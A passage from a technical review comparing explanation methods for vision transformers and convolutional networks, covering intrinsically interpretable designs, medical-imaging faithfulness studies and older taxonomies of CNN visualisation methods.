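where $v_n$ is the value vector of patch *n* and $\alpha^{(c)}_n$ is the attention that class *c* pays to it. The patch score $s_n$ is the same for every class. Two classes can therefore get different scores only if they attend differently, so training for accuracy also forces their attention maps apart. Paul and colleagues use this to answer the finding of Serrano and Smith that one can often change attention weights without changing the prediction.

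The argument is good, but a user could easily misread the maps. Suppose a photograph has two patches, an elephant's trunk with $s = 5$ and some grass with $s = 1$. The elephant query attends to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores 4.6. The zebra query must score lower, and since the attention weights sum to one, it can do so only by attending more to the grass. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it scores 1.8. The zebra map highlights the grass because attending to it lowers the score, even though the grass isn't evidence for a zebra. A map of $s_n\alpha^{(c)}_n$ would be less misleading than a map of attention alone.

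The full INTR model is also more complicated than the formula. It stacks several decoder layers and lets the class queries exchange information, and a standard decoder layer adds each query to its own output. Class scores could therefore differ for reasons other than attention to the image. Paul and colleagues built INTR on the object detector DETR rather than a plain ViT, so a difference in accuracy between INTR and a ViT would not be due to the class queries alone.

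INTR's multiple heads are its most useful feature. In photographs of the painted bunting, each of the eight heads attended to a different cue, and did so consistently across photographs, except in an image that the model misclassified. *Prompt-CAM* applies a similar idea to pre-trained ViTs such as DINO. For each class, it learns an extra input to the transformer, called a prompt, and it classifies from the corresponding outputs. This gives a DINO model a separate map for each class, which it lacked in the example of the gull over the waves.

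### Layers that reduce to one linear map

A linear model is easy to explain because its output is a sum of weight times input. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, designed a ViT that is linear in this sense for any one image, although the weights change from image to image:

$$y(x) = W(x)\,x, \qquad c_k(x) = [W(x)]_k \odot x$$

The contribution map $c_k$ multiplies each input value by its weight for class *k*, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score.

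Attention already has this form, since the attention matrix is a set of weights that depends on the image. Böhle and colleagues had to change most of the rest. They removed GELU, applied normalisation only where the model computes the attention matrix, and replaced the position embeddings with learned preferences for which positions attend to which. They also replaced the linear layers with the B-cos transform, which gives the model its name:

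$$\text{B-cos}(a; w) = \cos^{B-1}(a, w)\;\hat{w} \cdot a$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length one. With *B* = 2 and an input of length one, the output is 1 when the weight vector points the same way as the input. At an angle of 60 degrees, an ordinary layer would give 0.5, but B-cos gives 0.25. Poorly aligned weights produce small outputs, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to, and users can view the weights as coloured images.

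This alignment is needed because exactness alone doesn't make a map readable. Böhle and colleagues note that many ordinary networks are also linear for any one image, and that the resulting maps, which multiply each input by its gradient, are exact but very noisy.

Exactness also doesn't determine how much of the output to attribute to each input. For example, the function $x_1 x_2$ with inputs 2 and 3 can be written as the weight $x_2$ times the input $x_1$, which attributes the whole output of 6 to the first input, or the other way round, which attributes it all to the second. Both summaries are exact. B-cos makes this choice in every attention layer by treating the attention matrix as the weights, so it attributes the output to the values and none of it to the queries and keys. HiLRP also attributes nothing to the queries and keys.

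Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of four photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the right photograph. The built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best post-hoc method on the same models, and about twice as high in a perturbation test. These comparisons did not include the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues because no LRP rules exist for B-cos layers.

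### Patches that never exchange information

In the Hindered Transformer (HiT) of Jeanneret and colleagues, patch tokens pass through the feed-forward layers but never attend to one another, so each token contains information only from its own patch. The class token collects information from the patch tokens through attention but skips the feed-forward layers, which would mix that information together. The final class token is therefore a sum with one term for each patch in each layer. Applying the classifier to each term gives the explanation map, whose values add up to the class score.

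The patches' contributions still aren't independent. How much attention a patch gets depends on all the other patches, both through the softmax and through what the class token has already collected, so removing one patch would change the contributions of the rest. On HiT, the built-in map did better than post-hoc ones in the ImageNet insertion test, scoring 0.57 against 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for an adapted rollout. Jeanneret and colleagues concede that the map shows where the evidence was but not which features mattered.

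Restricting exchange between patches lowers accuracy. With no exchange, the base-size HiT reached 71.5% on ImageNet. Averaging blocks of four tokens as the network deepens raised this to 75.0%, but the map must then split each block's score evenly over its patches. In another variant, replacing the averaging with convolutions, which mix neighbouring patches more freely, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% but spoiled the explanation.

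### The price in accuracy and Rudin's argument

Jeanneret and colleagues compare several designs with ordinary transformers. The figures are percentages of correct labels, and the ProtoPFormer figures come from its own paper.

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B (ordinary) | 81.1 | 84.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| B-cos-B | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| HiT-B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
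| DeiT-S (ordinary) | 79.8 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| B-cos-S | 69.2 | – | – | – |
| ProtoPFormer-S | – | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| HiT-S | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 |

Böhle and colleagues, however, report that their B-cos ViTs did at least as well as conventional ones in almost every configuration. The two results are compatible because Böhle and colleagues trained both kinds of ViT for 100 epochs on the frozen features of a CNN, while the table compares a later version of B-cos with DeiT, which had its own, stronger training. They warn that ViTs are very sensitive to such choices. HiT's real gap is probably wider than the one in the table, because its training followed that of DeiT-III, which reaches 83.6% at base size.

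The size of this loss of accuracy matters to a wider dispute over whether to explain black boxes or use interpretable models instead. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be fully faithful. If it matched everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, she argues, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially on structured data with meaningful features, and offers ProtoPNet as an example for images. Kashefi and colleagues cite this paper beside their remark that interpretable models often struggle to match black boxes, though Rudin's view is nearly the opposite.

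For vision transformers, the evidence on accuracy is divided. ProtoPFormer supports Rudin's view, with better results than DeiT-S on birds and dogs and a loss of 1.5 points on cars. HiT and B-cos are evidence against it, at least with their training so far (Jeanneret and colleagues think HiT was still improving). The main difference is how much of the network each design constrains. ProtoPFormer adds an interpretable last step to a ViT that can otherwise mix information freely, while HiT constrains every layer.

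So the accurate designs are the most open to an old objection, that a readable prototype or concept may rest on features that nobody understands. If every annotated gull in the training set was photographed at sea, for example, a ConceptTransformer could learn to detect "orange bill" from the waves. The score for "gull" would still depend on the concept exactly as in the formula, but the explanation would be false because the concept's name is wrong. Such a design explains the last layer but leaves the layers before it unexplained.

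Supporters of Rudin's position can reply that this is progress, since whether the bill detector responds to bills is a narrower question than why the model answered "gull", and one can test it with photographs of gulls on land. This helps only to the extent that someone runs the test, which is a perturbation experiment of the kind that post-hoc methods also need. Rudin's point about fidelity also applies to intrinsic maps more than one might expect, since a B-cos map represents the sum exactly but does not show how the weights got their values.

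### Models trained to produce an explanation

IA-ViT keeps most of the ViT's architecture and adds a second output. Its predictor uses the class token, as usual. Its interpreter passes the patch tokens through one single-head attention layer to make a separate prediction, and that layer's attention weights serve as the explanation map. Qiang and colleagues train both together with three objectives: the predictor's output should be correct, the interpreter's output should match the predictor's, and the interpreter's attention should resemble that of the last ordinary layer.

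IA-ViT fails the test because its final label comes from the predictor alone. In the paper's ablation, removing the imitation objective reduced the interpreter's accuracy on pictures of cats and dogs to 49.4%, about chance, while the predictor scored 99.0%. With imitation, the two nearly always reach similar accuracy, but the interpreter can still produce the same labels as the predictor for different reasons. ViT Shapley's explainer is similar, but its training leaves the original classifier unchanged.

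Accuracy fell from 98.93% to 97.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.31% to 97.73% on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. The error rate more than doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on STL-10, although Qiang and colleagues call the average accuracy drop of 1.16% over four datasets insubstantial. The maps did better than four post-hoc methods in nearly all the insertion and deletion tests, but those methods explained an ordinary ViT, so part of the difference may be due to the models.

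eX-ViT, by Yu and colleagues, also relies on training. It feeds two altered versions of a photograph through twin branches, and its losses push the attention maps towards distinct and varied attributes. Since its task is to outline objects, a map that traces the object is a good answer to the task, which is different from a reason for a label.

### Moving the ability to explain between models

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder to draw the boundary between self-explaining transformers and post-hoc explanation. The method starts from CLIP, whose classifier compares an image with the embedded class names. It applies this classifier to the class token to get the label, as usual, and to every patch token to get a score for that patch.

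An untrained model gives poor patch scores, so they fine-tune CLIP twice on ImageNet, once for classification alone and once with an added loss that pulls the patch scores towards KernelSHAP values. The difference between the two sets of weights is the "explainability vector". They then add it to a model that somebody has fine-tuned for another task, such as recognising traffic signs:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + 0.7\,(\theta_{\text{ImageNet, explained}} - \theta_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

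The target model needs no further training and no examples of explanations. Average accuracy over ten datasets fell from 0.890 to 0.886. The rank correlation with KernelSHAP values rose from −0.145 to 0.200. Models trained on explanations for the target task itself reached 0.242.

A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction matters. But a vector learned from explanations shuffled among the images still recovered 96% of the gain in rank correlation, so much of what transfers is a general tendency to score some patches higher than others, regardless of the image. The shuffled version recovered only 57% of the gain for the single top-ranked patch, which depends more on the image's content.

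The edited model produces its explanation in the same run as its label, which is why Yoshikawa and colleagues call it self-explaining. It isn't intrinsic by the test, because the patch scores come from the final patch tokens, which can no longer affect the class token. The label and the explanation share most of their computation up to the last layers, but that doesn't make one depend on the other.

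The evidence for these explanations is therefore the same kind used to support post-hoc methods. When the researchers masked patches in order of their scores, the model's own explanations matched or beat KernelSHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random scores in all 40. Many designs with a stronger claim to be intrinsic have weaker results. But these results apply to the edited model, whose weights, and occasionally predictions, differ from the original's. For a deployed model that must not be changed, Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend post-hoc explainers such as KernelSHAP.

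## What the explanations are used for

Whether an explanation map is good enough depends on how it will be used. The phrase "application scenario" is ambiguous because it can mean either this use or the task the model performs, such as classifying X-rays or outlining objects. The two vary independently. With the same X-ray classifier, a radiologist may want to check one diagnosis, while a developer may want to know whether the model relies on labels printed on the film.

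The taxonomy of Kashefi and colleagues covers only the first sense, and only in one of its five branches, which is for tasks other than classification. Their introduction mentions that a doctor may want to see which part of an image led the model to predict a tumour, and that a developer may want to know what caused a false alarm. But the taxonomy does not include these uses, and they note in their closing discussion a lack of research on debugging ViTs with explanations.

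Four uses make different demands on a method:

| Use | What the method must provide | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one decision | a separate map for each class, faithful for this image and this model | change the highlighted area and run the model again |
| Finding reliance on irrelevant cues | faithful maps even where they look wrong, for many images | remove the suspected cue, or add it to other images |
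| Locating objects without pixel labels | good coverage of the object | compare with human annotations |
| Steering another component | a signal that is ready when the component needs it | compare the end result with that of a random signal |

### Checking one decision

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) examined two mistakes by a fine-tuned DINO model. The model classified a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence. The Grad-CAM map for the wrong class was strong around the nucleus, while the map for the right class was weaker and more diffuse. Barekatain and Glocker conclude that the model misread the cell's shape and granularity. The model also classified a benign breast lesion as malignant with 79% confidence. The map for "malignant" centred on the lesion, and they conclude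 that the model focused on features of the lesion such as asymmetry or irregular margins.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not whether the shape, texture or size of that part mattered. The labels "benign" and "malignant" both depend on the same lesion, so a doctor who sees it highlighted learns little about why the model predicted one rather than the other. To test whether the shape of the lesion's edge mattered, one could smooth the edge and see whether the prediction changes.

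The two cases come from a larger comparison of Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, which weights the attention matrices by the gradient for a chosen class before multiplying them together. Barekatain and Glocker fine-tuned four transformers on 17,092 blood cell images in eight classes and 780 breast ultrasound images in three classes. They ran insertion and deletion tests on 520 blood cell and 117 ultrasound validation images. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

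| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeiT | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM did better than gradient rollout on every architecture, but it did worse with ViT and Swin on the blood cell dataset. A random pixel order should score about zero if both tests replace pixels with the same filler. By that standard, only Grad-CAM with DINO did well on both datasets, and gradient rollout hardly beat chance with any model on either dataset.

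They also suggest weighing the quality of explanations when choosing a model. On ultrasound, this would mean choosing DINO, with 80.8% accuracy, over Swin, with 89.7%. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for a clearer map, particularly if the map can't distinguish the reasons for "benign" from those for "malignant".

Checking a map against a second method doesn't easily settle whether the map is right. In *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024) turned the maps of six post-hoc techniques for a ViT into black-and-white masks and measured how much the masks overlapped. They report significant disagreement and recommend using several different methods. Two methods with the same flaw can agree, so agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive.

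### Finding reliance on irrelevant cues

Someone looking for a fault in a model needs maps that show the fault, even if the maps look odd. In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) fine-tuned a base-size ViT on COVID-QU-Ex, a collection of 33,920 chest X-rays that show COVID-19, other lung infections or healthy lungs. The model reached 95.4% accuracy. They explained its predictions on 300 test images with LIME, attention rollout and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, which they call TransLRP.

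Komorowski and colleagues found TransLRP generally robust to imaging artefacts, but they cite one X-ray as a case where a spurious correlation lay behind the prediction. Their evidence is only how the map looks, so this remains a hypothesis. When LIME highlighted segments outside the lungs, they blamed the explanation. An implausible map can come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation, and only an experiment on the image can show which. One could cover the suspected artefact, or paste it into healthy X-rays, and check whether the predictions change.

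The measured faithfulness was also low. Komorowski and colleagues hid parts of each image and correlated the model's output with the attribution scores of those parts. A perfect map would score 1.

| Method | Faithfulness (standard deviation) | Sensitivity to small changes in the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 (0.13) | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.07 |
| TransLRP | 0.16 (0.18) | 0.06 |

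TransLRP ranked first, but its scores varied so much that many individual maps probably had almost no relation to the output. It scored lowest on COVID-19 images, at 0.07, compared with 0.22 on healthy lungs. Rollout isn't class-specific, so Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of its correlations, which means even a meaningless map would score above zero. They also reduced LIME to its top two segments, with no gradation between them, which limits how well it can correlate with anything.

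Averaging relevance maps over a large set of images is one way to check whether a model regularly relies on a cue, which a single suspicious map can't show. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* used this method with RETFound, a transformer for retinal images, to show which anatomical structures the model relied on across a population. The study averaged maps from left eyes only, so that the optic disc and the macula were always in about the same place. The method would probably miss a cue whose position varies, such as a label in a different corner of each image.

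### Locating lesions without pixel labels

A classifier trains on one label per image, so an explanation map that locates the lesion saves someone from outlining it by hand. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such maps locate disease for ViT-B/16 on four medical datasets. Medical experts drew boxes around the diseased area in 50 images from each dataset. Chung and colleagues ran the Pointing Game, then drew a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measured its overlap with the experts' box. The table gives both results, in that order, for the models pre-trained on labelled photographs.

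| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Raw attention | Relevance method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Child (colon polyps) | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| DUKE (breast tumours, MRI) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| Kvasir (inflamed oesophagus) | 0.80 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| MURA (bone X-rays) | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.56 |

Across all their models, Chung and colleagues recommend raw attention for finding the most important point and the relevance method for everything else. They warn that the large boxes in Kvasir and MURA inflate the scores on those datasets.

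For small lesions, the overlap measure has the opposite problem. The top 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 2,500 pixels, so if a tumour's box is the size of one patch, 256 pixels, even a perfect map can't score above about 0.10. This limit may partly explain the poor result on breast tumours, but it doesn't explain why Grad-CAM's peak missed all 50.

The model's pre-training mattered as much as the explanation method. On colon polyps, raw attention hit the target in 36% of images when the model was pre-trained on labels, and in 96% when it was pre-trained by reconstructing hidden patches (MAE). Both models classified more than 99.5% of images correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

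For this use, the segmentation test and the Pointing Game measure the right thing, and a map doesn't have to reflect the model's reasons. The same scores are a problem when people use them to choose an explanation for a diagnosis. *Interpretable Medical Imagery Diagnosis with Self-Attentive Transformers* (Lai, 2024) compares seven methods for ViTs in a table whose scores all come from the segmentation test. The ranking could mislead someone who wants to know why a model predicted cancer, though it is useful to someone who wants outlines.

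### A map on the lesion can miss the reason

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. The image shows a cloudy area in one lung and a tag from the intensive care ward. Hiding the cloudy area lowers the probability to 0.88, while hiding the tag lowers it to 0.2. A map that highlights the cloudy area would score a hit in the Pointing Game and could help a doctor find the infection. But it would misrepresent what the prediction was based on, and it would reassure the doctor about a model that relies mostly on tags.

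In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out that a map may overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or how it was prepared, even if the model did not use the lesion. They tested seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The model processes each scan slice by slice with DINOv3 and combines the slices with a second transformer. They used 792 scans for training and 116 for testing.

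In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion. The methods' scores on the deletion test still differed clearly, at least when the researchers removed patches by attention masking. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients position by position.

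| Method | Deletion, black patches | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

These averages cover all three classes, including scans with no lesion, so they don't isolate the maps that highlight a lesion. They do show that whether a method's map looks right in a malignant case is a poor guide to the method's overall faithfulness.

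The result depended mostly on the choice of filler. With black patches, which were far darker than anything in the scans, every method scored about the same as a random order, probably because the damage to the image outweighed the effect of losing evidence. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking as the most principled option, but Covert and colleagues found that it also shifts predictions unless the classifier has been trained on incomplete images.

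Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes to make them class-independent. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while raw attention scored 0.407. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from its access to the class. That access is useful for checking a diagnosis, because the doctor is asking about a particular class. The classifier was only 57% accurate and recognised only 53% of the malignant cases, so the ranking may differ for a better model.

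Chung and colleagues call Grad-CAM inadequate for ViTs, but it ranked first or tied for first in the insertion and deletion tests on breast MRI. The results differ partly because the explanations were judged for different uses. Chung and colleagues scored location, while the breast MRI study scored faithfulness. The tensor used to compute Grad-CAM may also matter, since it made a large difference in Covert and colleagues' test on MURA. Chung and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last self-attention layer.

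### What clinicians have judged

The most extensive recent study with clinicians concerns optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) trained a Swin transformer to recognise five retinal conditions and healthy retinas. It correctly classified 91.8% of images from an outside eye institute.

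Maliagkani and colleagues chose an explanation method in two phases. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist first rated 100 heat maps per method for visual quality and anatomical plausibility, which left three methods. Then 21 specialists used a five-point scale to rate how well the highlighted regions agreed with the model's diagnosis. TRAST, which Maliagkani's team had designed, received the highest ratings, followed by Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM.

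TRAST compares each token with the average of all tokens and highlights those that differ most. It uses neither the class score nor its gradient, so it would return the same map for any diagnosis. The specialists therefore preferred a method that can't show why the model chose one disease over another. Their preference makes sense because disease often looks different from the tissue around it, so a map of unusual spots will often highlight it. Maliagkani and colleagues say that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility and not the model's reasoning.

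The first phase is a more serious problem for anyone looking for faults in the classifier. If the classifier relied on something outside the retina, a faithful method would produce anatomically implausible maps and might fail the screening. The procedure suits a tool that shows doctors where disease is likely, but it could hide the errors that a developer needs to see.

Other studies collected ratings from clinicians. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 maps without knowing which model had produced them. Grad-CAM on a 3D CNN highlighted the right slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none. The paper reports better results for the transformer's attention maps, but this comparison changes both the model and the explanation method. *HybridCATNet* combines a CNN with a transformer to detect pneumonia,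 and clinicians rated its Grad-CAM maps an average of 4.6 out of 5 for coherence.

None of these ratings measures whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the map than without it. A study of this would need to include cases where the model is wrong, because a convincing map is most dangerous then. Maliagkani and colleagues mention the risk that explanations raise confidence without improving decisions. This risk is plausible because attention did not increase justified trust in Akula and Zhu's human studies.

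### Steering another component

Sometimes another part of the system uses the explanation map, and nobody looks at it. In X-Pruner, a documented case for ViTs, a learned mask determines which units to delete. On DeiT-S, this cut computation by nearly half and lowered accuracy by about one point.

These figures show that the pruned model works, but not how much the explanation contributed. Measuring that requires replacing the signal with a random one and keeping everything else the same. IA-RED² reports such a comparison. Its learned selection only narrowly beat random removal on photographs and lost to it on video, so a system that uses an explanation can succeed for other reasons.

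Timing limits the choice of method. EViT can use attention weights to drop patches because the model has already computed the weights before the patches are dropped. A gradient map for a class requires a complete run of the model and a backward pass, so it can't save computation in that same run. It could still guide a later step. For instance, some segmentation models accept a point or a box as a prompt, and a program could generate one from the peak of the map.

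The classifier's mistakes would carry over to the later step. If the photograph's main subject is the elephant but the classifier predicts "zebra", a faithful class-specific map will direct the segmentation model to the zebra. A class-independent map such as DINO's might still outline the elephant, so it would be the better choice for this purpose.

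## Classifications made for convolutional networks, compared

A heat map concerns a single prediction. Researchers studying CNNs also asked what the parts of a network had learned to detect, apart from any one prediction. In *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) call this task "interpretation" and use "explanation" only for justifying predictions. They note that people often conflate the two and that interpretation has received less attention. The early classifications of CNN methods differ from the ViT surveys mainly in giving interpretation a lot of space.

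### Three classes from 2016

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) sort methods into three classes based on both their goals and their algorithms.

Input modification methods change the image and measure the effect on the output or on a layer inside the network. They treat everything before that layer as a black box. The standard example slides a grey square across the image and turns the changes in activation into a heat map. A later version fills the square with random pixel values, because CNNs are very sensitive to edges and a uniform square might introduce a new feature. Grün and colleagues found in their own software that the colour of the square affects the result.

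Deconvolutional methods use the network's structure. They start from one activation and work out how much each unit in the layer below contributed to it, then repeat this down to the pixels. The class includes Deconvnet, which gave it its name, as well as plain backpropagation of gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. These methods differ mainly in how they pass values back through convolutions and through the ReLU. Suppose three units had the values 2, −1 and 3 before the ReLU, and the values −4, 5 and 6 now arrive from the layer above:

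| Method | What it blocks | Values passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | units that were negative on the way up | −4, 0, 6 |
| Deconvnet | negative values on the way down | 0, 5, 6 |
| Guided backpropagation | both | 0, 0, 6 |

Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest pictures, which Grün and colleagues count as progress. Sharpness makes a picture more plausible, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. The rules for the backward pass also assume that a unit is either on or off. In a ViT with GELU, an input of −0.5 gives an output of about −0.15 and a gradient of about 0.13, so ordinary backpropagation no longer blocks the unit. Applying guided backpropagation to such a ViT therefore requires a definition of "off".

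Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, fits this class of methods badly. Grün and colleagues say that the methods in it all work back to the input, but CAM only sums the last feature maps, weighted by the classifier's weights for one output class.

Input reconstruction methods produce a new image. Some search for an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Others search for one that causes the same activations as a given photograph, to find out what information the network has kept from it. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network to turn activations back into images. Once trained, it was several orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based search.

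A deconvolutional method can start from a class score to explain a prediction, or from a unit in the middle of the network to show what in the input image excited that unit. The scheme doesn't separate these two uses because the algorithm is the same. It does assume that a unit stands for some visual feature, so that a picture of whatever excites the unit is informative.

### Filters as mixtures of parts

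Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, announce six research directions and list five:

- visualisation of what a unit or layer responds to
- diagnosis of a trained network's representations
- disentanglement of the several patterns that one filter encodes
- explainable models, whose middle layers have a clear meaning
- "middle-to-end" learning, which uses those meanings to train a model with few annotations

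The directions are ordered from examining a finished network to building and using a different one. The last direction applies the others, so it is defined on a different basis from them, much like the group for other tasks that Kashefi and colleagues add.

Zhang and Zhu place Grad-CAM and LIME under diagnosis, which they divide into five kinds of research. One is finding the image regions behind an output, and others include attacks that change a prediction with minimal noise and searches for biased representations. Most of what the ViT surveys cover would therefore fit under finding image regions.

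One example of bias is a CNN that recognises facial attributes. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the score for "lipstick" barely changed, because the network was relying on other parts of the face. To find such faults, people first state how the attributes should be related, for example, that lipstick goes with heavy make-up and is unrelated to black hair. The method then identifies the relationships that the convolutional layers encode and checks for conflicts. This can expose a general fault that a single heat map would only hint at, but it covers only annotated attributes.

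Zhang and Zhu allow that a filter in a high layer may respond to more than one part of an animal, such as both the head and the tail. To separate these parts, they describe an explanatory graph in which each node stands for one part and the links record which parts occur together and how they are positioned relative to each other. Tens of thousands of nodes summarise tens of millions of units. Given three annotated examples of a part, the graph located that part with about a third less error than the next-best method. This shows that the nodes are good at finding parts, but not whether the classifier relies on the same parts.

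The alternative is to prevent the mixing during training. An interpretable CNN gives each filter in the high layers a loss that assigns it to one category. The filter should fire at one place in images of that category and not fire at all in other images. The loss is based on the assumption that a filter that fires in many places is probably detecting a texture or colour instead of a part. The loss only makes sense if a position in the feature map still corresponds to a position in the image.

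### Neurons, layers and words

*How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) covers four methods and compares them by what each one interprets. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a convolutional filter.

| Method | What it interprets | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | one neuron | a synthetic image |
| DeconvNet | one neuron | the pattern in a real photograph that excited it |
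| Network inversion | a whole layer | a reconstruction of the photograph |
| Network dissection | one neuron | the name of a concept |

None of the four methods is mainly meant to explain why a particular image received its label. Qin and colleagues justify the choice of methods by analogy with the visual cortex, where neuroscientists look for the stimulus that a cell responds to most strongly. Early areas of the cortex respond to edges and lines, and later areas respond to shapes and whole objects. The layers of a CNN show a similar progression.

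Activation maximisation starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the activation $a_{i,l}$ of neuron *i* in layer *l*. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(a_{i,l}(x) - \lambda(x)\right)$$

The term λ penalises unnatural images, such as those with a few extreme pixel values. Without it, the images for higher layers tend to be unrecognisable. The image therefore depends partly on the penalty, and two researchers using different penalties can get different images from the same neuron.

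Network inversion shows what information a layer preserves. In AlexNet, an early CNN, reconstructions from the convolutional layers look like blurrier versions of the original photograph. When researchers gave every value in the first fully connected layer the same size and kept only its sign, the reconstruction hardly changed, so nearly all the information was in which features were active. For most layers, setting the least important half of the values to zero improved the reconstruction. Qin and colleagues conclude that engineers can use inversion to choose which feature maps to prune.

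Network dissection tests each neuron against a collection of images called Broden, in which people have outlined objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. It takes the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations over all images, enlarges those regions to the size of the image and measures their overlap with each outlined concept. With $M_f(x)$ for the neuron's regions in image *x* and $L_c(x)$ for the outline of concept *c*, the score is

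$$\mathrm{IoU}_{f,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_f(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_f(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. For example, ten images might each show a wheel, with the neuron's region always the same size as the wheel. If the region coincides with the wheel in one image and doesn't overlap it in the other nine, the score is 1/19, or 0.053, and the neuron counts as a wheel detector. Zhang and Zhu instead describe the test as applying the threshold to each image separately and reporting the share of images that pass, which would be 10% here.

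Dissection assigns concepts to single filters, whereas Net2Vec, a later method, learns a weighted combination of filters for each concept. These combinations outlined concepts better than the best single filters did. About eight filters were enough for near-optimal results on materials and parts, and about 16 for objects. Researchers therefore had evidence by 2018 that a single filter often does not represent a concept on its own.

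### The return to decisions

Later surveys of CNNs focus more on explaining predictions. Ayyar (2021) focuses on methods that score each pixel's contribution to the decision, and divides those that use the network's internals by how they work in practice. Haar, Elvira and Ochoa (2023), in *An analysis of explainability methods for convolutional neural networks*, survey methods that show the reasoning behind a CNN's decisions, with safety-critical uses in mind. This scope is defined by the question the methods answer and requires no assumptions about filters. Interpreting a neuron is included only if it helps explain a decision.

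*Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ibrahim and Shafiq, 2023) sorts methods into four classes: those that modify the architecture, simplify the network's representations, analyse the relevance of features, or visualise interpretations. The first two classes describe what happens to the network, the third what the user learns, and the fourth the form in which the user learns it. A heat map can therefore belong to both the third and the fourth. Ibrahim's *Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Visual Explanations in Images* uses nearly the same classes and introduces Augmented Score-CAM, which is an example of this overlap. The method makes heat maps for several altered copies of an image and merges them, so it measures relevance and presents it visually. Fantozzi and Naldi object that the five ViT groups mix criteria, and the same objection applies to these classes.

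These four classes have an advantage over the schemes of 2016 and 2018 because their names don't mention filters or feature maps, so one could sort ViT methods into them without renaming the classes. In *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification*, Hasić and Krivić also use classes that could apply to any architecture: explanations based on features, concepts, contrasts or sample images.

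### The groups side by side

The table matches four of these schemes with the five groups of Kashefi and colleagues. It splits their group of common attribution methods in two because the older schemes separate gradient methods from masking methods. The last column is based on the names of the classes and is the least certain.

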